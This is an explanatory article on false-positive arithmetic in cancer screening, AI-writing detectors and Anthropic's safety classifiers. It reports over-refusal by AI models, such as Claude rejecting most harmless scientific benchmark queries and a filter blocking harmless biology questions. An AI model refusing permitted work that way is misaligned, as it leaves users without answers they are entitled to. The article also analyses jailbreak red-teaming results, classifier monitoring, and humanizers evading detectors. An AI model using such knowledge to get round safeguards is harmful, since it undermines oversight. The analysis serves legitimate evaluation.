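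The effect of cutting the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points depends on the starting rate. The next table applies that cut to the people in PATHFINDER 2 at different starting rates, with 173 cancers found in every row. The cut removes about 32 false alarms each time.

| False-positive rate | Relative reduction | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% → 4.9% | 2% | 9.9% → 10.1% |
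| 1% → 0.9% | 10% | 35.4% → 37.8% |
| 0.36% → 0.26% | 28% | 60.3% → 67.7% |
| 0.16% → 0.06% | 62% | 77.4% → 90.1% |

The cut makes almost no difference to what a positive result means when the starting false-positive rate is 5%, roughly that of British radiologists reading mammograms. The same cut adds more than seven percentage points to the positive predictive value when it starts from Galleri's measured rate. The absolute reduction is identical in all four rows, so it doesn't reflect this difference, while the relative reduction rises with the gain.

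Sensitivity affects predictive value less than the false-positive rate does, as Balayla noted. With the English trial's sensitivity and its own false-positive rate, PATHFINDER 2 would have had a predictive value of 54.2%. So a drop of 8.6 points in sensitivity lowers predictive value about as much as a rise of 0.1 points in the false-positive rate.

A drop in sensitivity can cancel out much of the gain from fewer false positives. In the first PATHFINDER study, the refined version of the test cut the false-positive rate by about 44%. Its positive predictive value would have been about 52% if it had found as many cancers as the early version, but it found fewer, so the value was only 43.1%.

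Galleri's predictive value depends on the population screened. In younger people with half the cancer rate of PATHFINDER 2's participants, it would be about 43%, even with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. The mix of cancers also matters, because Galleri misses many early breast and prostate cancers. When Nabavizadeh and colleagues exclude those two types, its sensitivity in PATHFINDER 2 rises from 39.3% to 54.9%. They also list predictive values from ordinary use that range from 49.4% among GRAIL's commercial customers to 78.6% at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, a spread that differences between the patients could easily explain.

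Predictive values can also differ between trials because of how often people take the test. PATHFINDER 2 tested everyone once and had a predictive value of 60.3%. In the English trial, the value was 58.0% in the first round and 52.0% over all three, according to LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026). The first-round figure is the fairer comparison, and it is only about two points lower than PATHFINDER 2's. A first round of screening finds cancers that have been growing undetected for some time, which leaves fewer easily detected ones for later rounds.

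### Predictive value and lives saved

Even if every positive result were correct, screening might not help anyone, because the test might find only cancers that doctors can no longer cure or that would never have caused harm. Measuring the benefit requires comparing outcomes for people who have the test with outcomes for similar people who don't, and PATHFINDER 2 had no comparison group.

The English trial randomly assigned about 142,000 people to have either Galleri alongside ordinary screening or ordinary screening alone. It missed its main goal, which was to reduce the number of cancers diagnosed at stage 3 or 4, when the disease is advanced. LabMedica reports that the ratio of late-stage diagnoses between the groups was 1.03 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14) for the 12 types of cancer the researchers had chosen in advance.

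Some of the other results are more encouraging. In those 12 types, the NHS-Galleri trial reports 9% fewer stage 4 diagnoses in the first round, 22% fewer in the second and 26% fewer in the third. Its announcement doesn't include the number of diagnoses behind these percentages, so a reader can't tell how many people avoided a stage 4 diagnosis. Stage 3 diagnoses rose, especially in the first round, which may be why the combined total for stages 3 and 4 didn't fall. Some people may have learned of their cancer at stage 3 instead of stage 4, which could well be valuable to them, but it isn't yet evidence that they live longer.

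Doctors diagnosed 3,637 cancers in the group that had Galleri and 3,400 in the group that didn't, as The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports. As in the Swedish mammography trial, some of the extra 237 might never have harmed anyone. The researchers plan to study deaths from cancer in a few years.

American regulators have had to weigh the test before those results arrive. In September 2026, a panel of outside advisers to the FDA voted 10 to 0 that Galleri is safe but only 6 to 4 that it is effective. They voted 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). The FDA doesn't have to follow the panel's advice. Vohnoutka notes in *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works* that some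 panel members acknowledged that key evidence was missing.

The number of people who get a false alarm also depends on how many take the test, which the predictive value doesn't reflect. If 10 million people like those in PATHFINDER 2 took the test in a year, about 36,000 would get a false alarm. In the study, 46% of people with a false alarm had an invasive procedure during the first stage of follow-up, and it typically took 70 days to finish the investigation without finding cancer. At that rate, about 16,500 of the 36,000 would have an invasive procedure. GRAIL intends Galleri to be used alongside existing screening, so these false alarms would add to those from mammograms and other tests. Lowering the false-positive rate by 0.1 points would spare nearly 10,000 of the 36,000 people a false alarm.

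## AI-writing detectors and repeated tests of the same person

Most people have a given cancer screening test once a year at most, but a university that runs every essay through an AI-writing detector may test the same student dozens of times over a degree. A false-positive rate that looks small for one essay can therefore give an honest student a substantial risk of being wrongly flagged at least once.

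### What the detectors' makers claim

An AI-writing detector is software that estimates whether an AI system wrote a text by looking for statistical patterns, such as how predictable the words are. Many universities get their detector from Turnitin, a company whose software also checks students' work for plagiarism. Turnitin's detector estimates what percentage of a document is AI-written and reports it to the instructor. Some institutions set a threshold for acting on this score. At Geneva College, for example, staff investigate any paper that scores 25% or more (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026, *Heads we win, tails you lose*).

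The companies' own figures for false positives are low. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, Turnitin's chief product officer, Chechitelli, puts the rate below 1% for documents in which the detector marks at least 20% of the text as AI-written. Turnitin doesn't show a number for lower scores, because they are more often wrong. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* claims a rate of about 1 in 10,000 overall and 1 in 25,000 for academic essays.

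Vanderbilt University in Tennessee cited Turnitin's 1% false positive rate when it switched off the detector in August 2023, four months after the launch. Its *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023) notes that the university submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. At that rate, the detector could have wrongly labeled around 750 of them as AI-written. Halving the rate would have left 375, while a rate of 0.01% would have left seven or eight. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin hadn't explained how the detector worked, and that detectors were more likely to flag people writing in a second language.

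Washington State University made a similar calculation when it canceled its contract for the detector. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) applies a 1% rate to the 148,547 pieces of work the university checked in fall 2024 and gets about 1,485 false flags. That is probably too high, because the rate applies only to human-written work. If AI had written a third of the work, there would have been about 990 false flags. This problem has little effect on Vanderbilt's calculation, because nearly all of its 2022 papers were human-written, as ChatGPT came out at the end of that November.

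### One honest student and 40 essays

Suppose an honest student submits n essays, and the detector wrongly flags each one with probability f, independently of the others. The chance that it clears all of them is (1−f) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1−f)ⁿ

The table gives the result for 40 essays.

| False-positive rate | At least one false flag | Two or more |
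|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.08% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | less than 0.001% |

Halving the false positive rate from 1% to 0.5% still leaves the student with a nearly one in five chance of at least one false flag. Cutting it from 1% to 0.01% removes almost all of the risk.

Halving the rate cuts the chance of at least one false flag by only 45%, because some students who would have had two false flags still have one. Halving a higher rate reduces this chance even less. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of essays would flag 98.5% of honest students at least once, and one that wrongly flags 5% would still flag 87%.

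### Recent tests of false positives

Independent tests suggest that the best current detectors wrongly flag much less than 1% of ordinary human writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 passages written by people before 2020. The false positive rates below are for three of the paper's six types of text.

| Text | Average length | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
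|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| News articles | 460 words | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

All three detectors made the most mistakes on the shortest of these texts. Turnitin raised its minimum length from 150 words to 300 in 2023, partly to reduce false positives. Jabarian and Imas also tested RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, which wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of passages, depending on the type of text. The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on these passages, so the detectors might do somewhat worse on new ones. None of the passages were student essays.

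Epoch AI, a research organization, tested AI-writing detectors on 495 passages by 99 human authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human-written passages would still flag none of 495 about one time in 20, so the zero scores don't rule out an error rate that high. At that rate, an honest student who submitted 40 essays would have a 21% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

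*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval 0.0005% to 0.11%). Even at the top of that range, someone who wrote 40 texts without AI would have only about a 4% chance of being flagged at least once. But Pangram also missed 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences, the lowest and highest rates among the fields tested.

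The most relevant evidence for students comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), in which Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran two detectors on real essays from applications to an American master's program. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Any flag on an essay from 2020 to 2022 was almost certainly false, because the last deadline in that period came one day after ChatGPT's release.

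Pangram's "AI" label wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.3% of those applicants. For GPTZero's "AI" label, counting only high-confidence results, the figure was 0.8%. A person who sends eight applications with five essays each submits 40 essays. If errors are independent from one application to the next, the chance of at least one false flag across all 40 is about 2% with Pangram and 6% with GPTZero.

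Pangram can also label a text as a mixture of human and AI writing. When Isley and colleagues counted those labels as flags, Pangram wrongly flagged between 6.3% and 11.9% of applicants, depending on the year. Over 40 essays, the risk of at least one false flag would be between 41% and 64%. The detector can therefore be fairly safe or very risky for an honest student, depending on which labels the university acts on.

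None of these tests covers Turnitin's detector, and one product's results don't show how well another performs. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a test by an American writers' organization in which some detectors correctly identified every human text.

### Text that a person wrote and AI edited

Many students write their own essays and then ask a chatbot to improve the wording. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested how detectors respond to this kind of editing, using published research abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a Google model had revised the same abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For revised abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% and GPTZero 49%.

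Whether those flags are false positives depends on the university's rules. Karr and colleagues call the revisions light edits, but their instructions allowed the model to rewrite the prose, which goes well beyond fixing grammar. A university that forbids such help might consider the flags correct, but one that allows it would be accusing many students who had followed the rules. It could not estimate how many from a published rate of 0.01% for purely human writing.

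Students who disguise AI-written text can often avoid the detectors. Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written versions through a "humanizer," a program that rewords text to hide its origin, and the two detectors then flagged fewer than 4% of them. An honest student who uses AI for polish may therefore be more likely to face an accusation than someone who disguises an essay written entirely by AI.

### When errors cluster on certain writers

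The 40-essay calculation assumes that a false flag on one essay doesn't make another more likely. But if a detector mistakes a particular style for AI writing, it will keep flagging the same students. The next table shows results for 1,000 hypothetical honest students who each submit 40 essays. In the last column, all the false flags fall on 50 students who write in that style.

| Average false-positive rate | False flags in total | Students flagged if errors are spread evenly | Students flagged if errors fall on 50 students |
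|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 331 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 182 | 49 |
| 0.01% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When false flags cluster, fewer people ever get one, but those people get many. If the average false-positive rate is 1%, each of the 50 students has a rate of 20% and can expect eight false flags. Halving the rate still leaves them with about four each, and only one of the 50 gets none. An investigator who assumed that errors were independent would see four flags on one student as overwhelming evidence of cheating, even though one quirk of the student's style might have caused all four.

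Early detectors often wrongly flagged the same essays. In a 2023 experiment, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by people writing English as a second language. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays on average, but almost none by American eighth-graders, according to Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026). All seven flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have agreed on about three at most. Some institutions tell staff to confirm a flag by running the essay through other detectors. Bassett and colleagues object that detectors with shared flaws can't confirm one another, and this result supports their objection.

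Critics still cite the 61% figure, as in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), but it may no longer describe the leading detectors. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had submitted English test scores. But they studied applicants to a competitive graduate program, so weaker writers could fare worse.

Their data also allow a direct check of whether errors cluster by applicant. The last column of the table shows the share of applicants Pangram would have flagged if its errors on five essays were independent, again counting "mixed" labels as flags.

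| Year | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants wrongly flagged | Applicants expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| 2021 | 1.6% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| 2022 | 2.8% | 11.9% | 13.2% |

The share of applicants flagged was more than four times the share of essays flagged, and only slightly below what independent errors would produce. If Pangram had made all its mistakes on a few people's writing, the two shares would have been close. Independence is therefore a good approximation here, though the errors may cluster slightly. There could still be a few students whose writing is repeatedly misflagged, because the averages would not reveal them.

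Errors might also cluster by subject. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that Karr and colleagues had not altered, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. They describe detector errors as "structured, not random," but some of the theologians may have used AI. That explanation is quite plausible because none of the older abstracts were flagged.

### The unknown share of AI-written essays

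An instructor with a flagged essay wants to know the chance that the flag is right, called the positive predictive value. This chance depends on the share of essays that are AI-written, which a university cannot reliably measure. In the table, the detector is assumed to catch 90% of AI-written essays.

| Share of essays that are AI-written | Predictive value at a 1% false-positive rate | At 0.5% | At 0.01% |
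|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 65% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.99% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the probability that a flag is correct could be slightly below 50% or almost 100%, depending on how common cheating is. Halving the rate matters a lot if cheating is rare but very little if it is common.

The share of essays that a detector flags can differ from the share that are AI-written. Turnitin's detector marked at least 20% of the text as AI-written in 10.3% of the 65 million papers it checked in its first few months, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023). At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 10% of the papers would be AI-written if the detector caught 90% of such papers, or 19% if it caught half. The share flagged also depends on the detector and on which labels count as a flag, and it ranged from 23% to 54% in Isley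 and colleagues' 2025 applications.

If the false-positive rate is trustworthy, the flag rate can still put a lower limit on the average predictive value. Turnitin's detector flagged about 6.7 million of 65 million papers. A 1% false-positive rate would have produced at most 650,000 false flags, so at least 90% of the flags would have been right. But 650,000 false flags could still lead to many accusations, and the average doesn't apply to every class, because any flag in a class where nobody used AI is false.

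### Whether a flag should count as evidence

Some people accept detectors as one piece of evidence among several. Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, is quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* as saying that a detection should be "a kick-off to a conversation." The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* calls the score "information, not an indictment." Karr and colleagues would allow a detector, if at all, only as part of a review that includes drafts, revision history and the student's own account of the work. Mashabane (2026) reports in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* that several South African universities take a similar view, while others have dropped detectors.

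Others consider detectors unfit for accusations, whatever their published error rates. Bassett and colleagues argue that nobody can check a flag on a real essay, because there is no record of who wrote it. A doctor can follow a positive screening test with a biopsy, but an investigator has no equivalent. In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026), who used to build plagiarism software, makes the same contrast with copied passages, for which a university can produce the original source.

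Bassett and colleagues also doubt that further evidence is independent of the detector's score. Someone who has already seen a high score may take tidy structure or a change in style as confirmation, even though plenty of people write that way. They don't accept confessions as proof that the detector was right, since students may confess under pressure. They also question the published error rates, because researchers measure them mostly on writing from before ChatGPT, and people who now read a lot of AI-written text may have begun to write more like it.

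Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning guilt must be more likely than innocence. Bassett and colleagues argue that a detector's score can't meet this standard. If the detector has a 1% false-positive rate and catches 90% of AI-written essays, a positive result fails the standard only if fewer than about 1.1% of essays are AI-written. With a 0.01% false-positive rate, it fails only if fewer than about 1 in 9,000 are, which is hard to believe of most universities today. A hundredfold cut in false positives therefore largely answers the objection that the share of AI-written essays is unknown. It doesn't establish that the 0.01% rate applies to a particular student's writing, or give that student a way to contest the score.

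Drafts, notes and a discussion of the essay can help with both problems if the university considers them with an open mind. Cases without such evidence often fail. At Washington State, 33% of the hearing board's cases about improper AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. Those findings don't prove that the students were innocent, but each student still had to go through a hearing.

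## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers and the 87% drop in refusals

A false flag from an AI safety filter usually just leaves someone without an answer, which is less serious than the hearing a student can face when a writing detector wrongly flags their work. But the safety filter checks every conversation.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, uses classifiers to screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers defend against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. They block whatever they flag, including some harmless questions.

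In January 2026, Anthropic announced new jailbreak classifiers in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. According to the company, they refused 0.05% of harmless queries, "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system." The original rate was 0.38%, so the absolute reduction was 0.33 percentage points, and refusals would fall from 3,800 per million harmless queries to 500. Someone who asks Claude 1,000 ordinary questions a year would go from about four refusals to one every two years.

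The arithmetic is correct, but 0.38% is only one of several rates that Anthropic could have used as the starting rate.

### Six possible comparisons

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the original system and gave refusal rates for three versions of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper behind the January announcement, gives rates for three more systems: the previous generation and two designs the researchers tried before the final one. The table compares each rate with the new system's 0.05%.

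| Earlier system | Refusal rate | New system's rate | Difference per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, all four weapon types | about 44% | 99.9% lower | about 439,500 fewer |
| 2025 improved version, all four weapon types | 1.74% | 97% lower | 16,900 fewer |
| 2025 improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 87% lower | 3,300 fewer |
| Last generation | 0.073% | 32% lower | 230 fewer |
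| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 32% higher | 120 more |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 39% higher | 140 more |

The exchange classifier evaluates a user's message and Claude's reply together, whereas the previous generation evaluated them separately. The two-stage cascade adds a classifier that uses less compute and selects which exchanges need further checking. Both refused fewer queries than the final system.

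Anthropic could have chosen a more flattering comparison. The new system covers all four weapon types, so the 1.74% version matches its topics more closely than the 0.38% version does, and using it as the baseline would have given a 97% drop. Any of the 2025 rates is a reasonable baseline for measuring progress since Anthropic first described the method, but someone who already used Claude with the last generation of classifiers would care more about the 32% figure.

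In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a September 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it had reduced false positives "by a factor of ten" since first describing the classifiers, and by a factor of two since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May. Those ratios fit a fall to 0.038% from 0.38% and from 0.073%, so they probably describe the exchange classifier. The tenfold cut and the 87% drop reported in January both seem to start from 0.38%, so the second is probably not a further reduction on top of the first. January's rate was slightly higher than September's.

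### Differences in what the rates measure

The 0.38% and the 0.05% come from different systems, and the researchers measured them in different ways.

| | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | One for the user's messages and one for Claude's replies | A cheap first check, then a classifier that reads both sides |
| Topic | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
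| Model protected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Traffic | 5,000 conversations from the Claude.ai app | A month of live queries, ending January 1, 2026 |
| What the rate counts | Refusals beyond those of the unguarded model | All queries that the classifiers flagged |

The thresholds also differ. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives under set limits. One limit was a 0.5-percentage-point increase on longer conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. The 0.38% therefore partly reflects how many false positives the researchers were willing to accept. With a limit of 1 point, the same classifiers might have had a higher starting rate, which would have made the later drop look bigger.

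*Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids this problem when comparing individual components by setting each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then measuring how many attacks get through. Antonissen and colleagues did the reverse with lung scans, fixing the number of cancers caught and comparing false positives. Either method is fairer than comparing false-positive rates at unrelated thresholds.

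The two rates may also use different units. The 2025 evaluation used conversations, while the 2026 paper reports the share of queries refused. If Sharma and colleagues counted a conversation as refused when the classifiers blocked any message in it, the older rate would be higher simply because each conversation had several chances for a mistake. With five queries per conversation and independent errors, 0.05% of queries would be about 0.25% of conversations. The drop from 0.38% would then be 34% rather than 87%.

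The 0.05% is a flag rate, so it includes any queries the classifiers were right to stop. In its announcement, Anthropic treats every flag as a refusal of a harmless query. Because almost all queries are harmless, 0.05% is effectively an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Correct flags would also make the relative reduction look too small. If 100 of the flags per million were correct in both the previous system and the new one, false positives would have fallen from 630 to 400 per million, a reduction of 37% instead of 32%.

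During that month, the new system ran as a "shadow deployment", in which the classifiers scored live queries without blocking them. The paper's rates for the earlier systems come from their first week in real use. A person whose question gets blocked may reword it and trigger the classifier again, which adds refusals that a shadow test would not record. People trying a system in its first week may also ask different questions from those who use it later. So the 32% cut is also an imperfect comparison, though it is probably a better guide than the 87% cut to what changed for existing users.

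### A starting rate based on 19 refusals

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 extra refusals. Anthropic noted in a 2025 post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, that the increase was not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced it.

A relative reduction divides by the starting rate, so an error in that rate can change the percentage a lot. The table keeps the new rate at 0.05% and varies the true increase that the 2025 classifiers caused.

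| True increase in 2025 | Extra refusals expected in 5,000 conversations | Relative reduction to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 30 | 92% |
| 0.38% | 19 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 50% |
| 0.05% | 2.5 | none |
| 0% | 0 | cannot be calculated |

If a result isn't statistically significant, the true value could be zero, and a percentage reduction becomes meaningless when the starting rate is near zero. The absolute reduction is also uncertain, but only by as many percentage points as the starting rate.

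Statistical agencies have rules for such small counts. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues explain in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality* that, for the years 1989 to 2022, official US reports printed an asterisk instead of any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths. The typical chance error in a count of rare events is about the square root of the count. For 19 deaths, just under the cutoff, that is about 4.4 deaths, or 23% of the count.

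The count of 19 extra refusals, however, is probably more reliable than Anthropic's remark suggests. The error bars in the 2025 results treat the refusal rates with and without classifiers as varying independently. But both rates came from the same conversations, and a classifier can only add refusals, so most of the 19 were probably real. As a simple count, 19 has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 30, which would put the drop between 78% and 92%. That range allows only for chance, and the differences in topic, threshold and traffic could easily matter more.

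### Refusals of harmless chemistry questions

An average over all conversations doesn't show how often the classifiers block people working on subjects close to the forbidden ones. Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers behind the 0.38% figure on three sets of chemistry material.

| Material | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations on all subjects | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test | 1.5% |
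| Chatbot users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26% |

The 3.4% is in addition to the 3.6% of those conversations that Claude refused without the classifiers. The classifiers were wrong nearly 70 times as often on the hardest questions as on average traffic. If errors were independent, someone who asked five of the hardest questions would have about a 78% chance of at least one refusal, compared with about 2% for five average questions.

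A small group of users can account for most of the refusals. If one conversation in 100 involved chemistry as hard as the GPQA questions, those conversations would contribute 0.26 percentage points of the 0.38% average refusal rate, or about two thirds. The other 99 would have a refusal rate of about 0.12%.

If the 87% average drop applied evenly to all questions, the refusal rate on the hardest ones would fall from 26% to about 3.4%, which is still one in 29. The evidence is mixed on whether chemists' refusals fell by more or less than the average. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions at the same level of protection, so the problem may shrink as classifiers improve. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new system's first check flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

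Newer models still refuse many harmless scientific questions. In *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 74.8% of the harmless queries but only 54.5% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 26.0% of the harmless queries. These results suggest that an average over all traffic is a poor guide to how often a model will refuse a scientist's harmless questions. They don't contradict the 0.05% figure, because the refusals may come from the models' own training as well as from classifiers, and benchmark questions are unlikely to resemble everyday use.

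### Two-stage screening

The new system's first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude produces internally as it processes a conversation. The probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, far more than the 0.05% of queries that the system ultimately refuses. Flagged exchanges go to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

Out of every million queries, the probe flags about 55,000 for a second check and the system refuses about 500, so more than 99% of the flagged exchanges continue as normal. If Anthropic had published the probe's flag rate as the refusal rate, the new system would have looked much worse than the last generation. Another program checks the flagged exchanges, whereas in a security team's queue each one would take up an analyst's time.

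A developer has good reason to set a low threshold for the first-stage probe and accept many false positives, because the second classifier can correct a false flag but never receives an attack that the probe misses. Suppose the first stage catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those. Together they catch about 94%, and no improvement to the second stage could raise the total above 99%.

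This only works if the first stage uses very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an example using two of Google's Gemma models. A probe on the larger one needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while running even the smaller one as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. Almost all of the computation comes from the second stage, which runs on only 5.5% of traffic.

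A vendor could describe halving the false positives in either the first stage or the final decision as "50% fewer false positives". Halving them in the first stage would cut the computing used for screening by nearly half but might not prevent any refusals. Halving them in the final decision would prevent up to 250 refusals per million queries but save almost no computing.

### What a refusal costs

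A refusal in the final stage is usually a small inconvenience for someone using the chat app. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, the person sees an error message and can rephrase the question or continue with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model with different safeguards. However, the older model may give a worse answer.

When software sends requests to Claude automatically, a refusal is a failed request, and it might halt a long job if no code handles it. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, Anthropic recommends adding code that detects the failure, retries with the older model and records the incident. Anthropic also offers exemptions to vetted researchers, which could remove much of the burden on the people the classifiers block most often.

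The next table shows the chance that a job with 1,000 harmless requests has at least one refusal, assuming that errors are independent and the published rates apply to each request.

| Refusal rate | Chance of at least one refusal |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | 98% |
| 0.073% | 52% |
| 0.05% | 39% |

Even after an 87% drop, about two in five of these jobs would have at least one refusal. But errors may cluster, as with student essays. A job that processes chemistry papers could have many refusals, and its developer would need the retry code at any of these rates.

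Anthropic has since made switching to a weaker model the standard response in another filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology questions trigger this filter about 85% less often than before.

### Computing cost and serious failures

The refusal rate is the least impressive of the new system's improvements over the last generation.

| | Last generation | New system | Relative reduction |
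|---|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost (last generation = 100) | 100 | 3.5 | 96.5% |
| Serious failures per million attempts to break the system | 18.7 | 5.1 | 73% |
| Refusals per million queries | 730 | 500 | 32% |

The choice of comparison also affects the compute figure. The 40-fold reduction in the paper's abstract is relative to the exchange classifier, which used 50% more compute than the last generation. Compared with the last generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. The exchange classifier also refused fewer queries than the new system, so the 40-fold reduction and the 87% drop come from comparisons with different earlier systems.

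Both multiples refer to the added cost of screening, which is only part of the cost of running Claude. The 2025 classifiers raised the total cost by 23.7%, and Anthropic says the new system adds roughly 1%. If running Claude without classifiers costs 100, the total falls from 123.7 to 101, so a 96% cut in the added cost is only an 18% cut in the total. These percentages are approximate because the 1% applies to Claude Opus 4, which is larger than the model in the 2025 test, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. An 18% saving would still be worth a great deal to a company that spends heavily on computing.

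The evidence that the new system is more robust is weaker. Anthropic paid outside testers to try to break each system. It counted a serious failure when an attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. The previous system had 13 serious failures in about 695,000 attempts, and the new system had one in about 198,000.

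At the old failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious failures, so having only one is good but not conclusive. If the two systems were equally robust, there would still be about a 15% chance of the new one having at most one of the 14 failures. One more failure would have cut the improvement from 73% to 46%. Kochanek and colleagues describe a cautious test for small counts, which checks whether the confidence intervals of the two rates overlap. These overlap heavily, at about 10 to 32 failures per million attempts for the old system and 0.1 to 28 for the new one.

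Other results make a real improvement more likely. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade each had about nine serious failures per million attempts, less than half the last generation's rate. On a separate set of about 7,000 stored attack conversations, combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Testers of the new system could also earn larger rewards and got sample questions in advance, which should have made failures easier to find. However, Anthropic had replaced four of the eight test questions, and it may have been harder to get the model to answer the new ones.

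The new system refuses about 140 more queries per million than the two-stage cascade, but this may be reasonable because it costs about an eighth as much to run and had a 42% lower rate of serious failures in testing. The cost saving is well established, but the lower failure rate is based on a single failure in 198,000 attempts.

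## Claude Fable 5's biology filter and the 85% cut in blocked requests

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow range of questions about weapons. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, had a much broader filter that blocked almost every question about biology. On August 7, Anthropic announced a new version of the filter that reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. This was a big improvement for people who ask the chat app about symptoms or lab results. On the platform that developers use to build Claude into their own software, the same update reduced blocks of all kinds by only about 7%.

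### Blocking biology on purpose

When one of Fable 5's filters flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, the filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic worried that well-resourced groups could use the model for dangerous biological research, and was no longer sure that blocking a few weapons-related topics was enough. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

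*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes an early outside test that used 120 harmless questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that Anthropic had also used on its older classifiers.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
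| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate was 36%, but it mostly reflects which subjects the testers picked. The rates for individual subjects are also rough, because each subject had only 15 questions. Even 15 blocked out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 78%.

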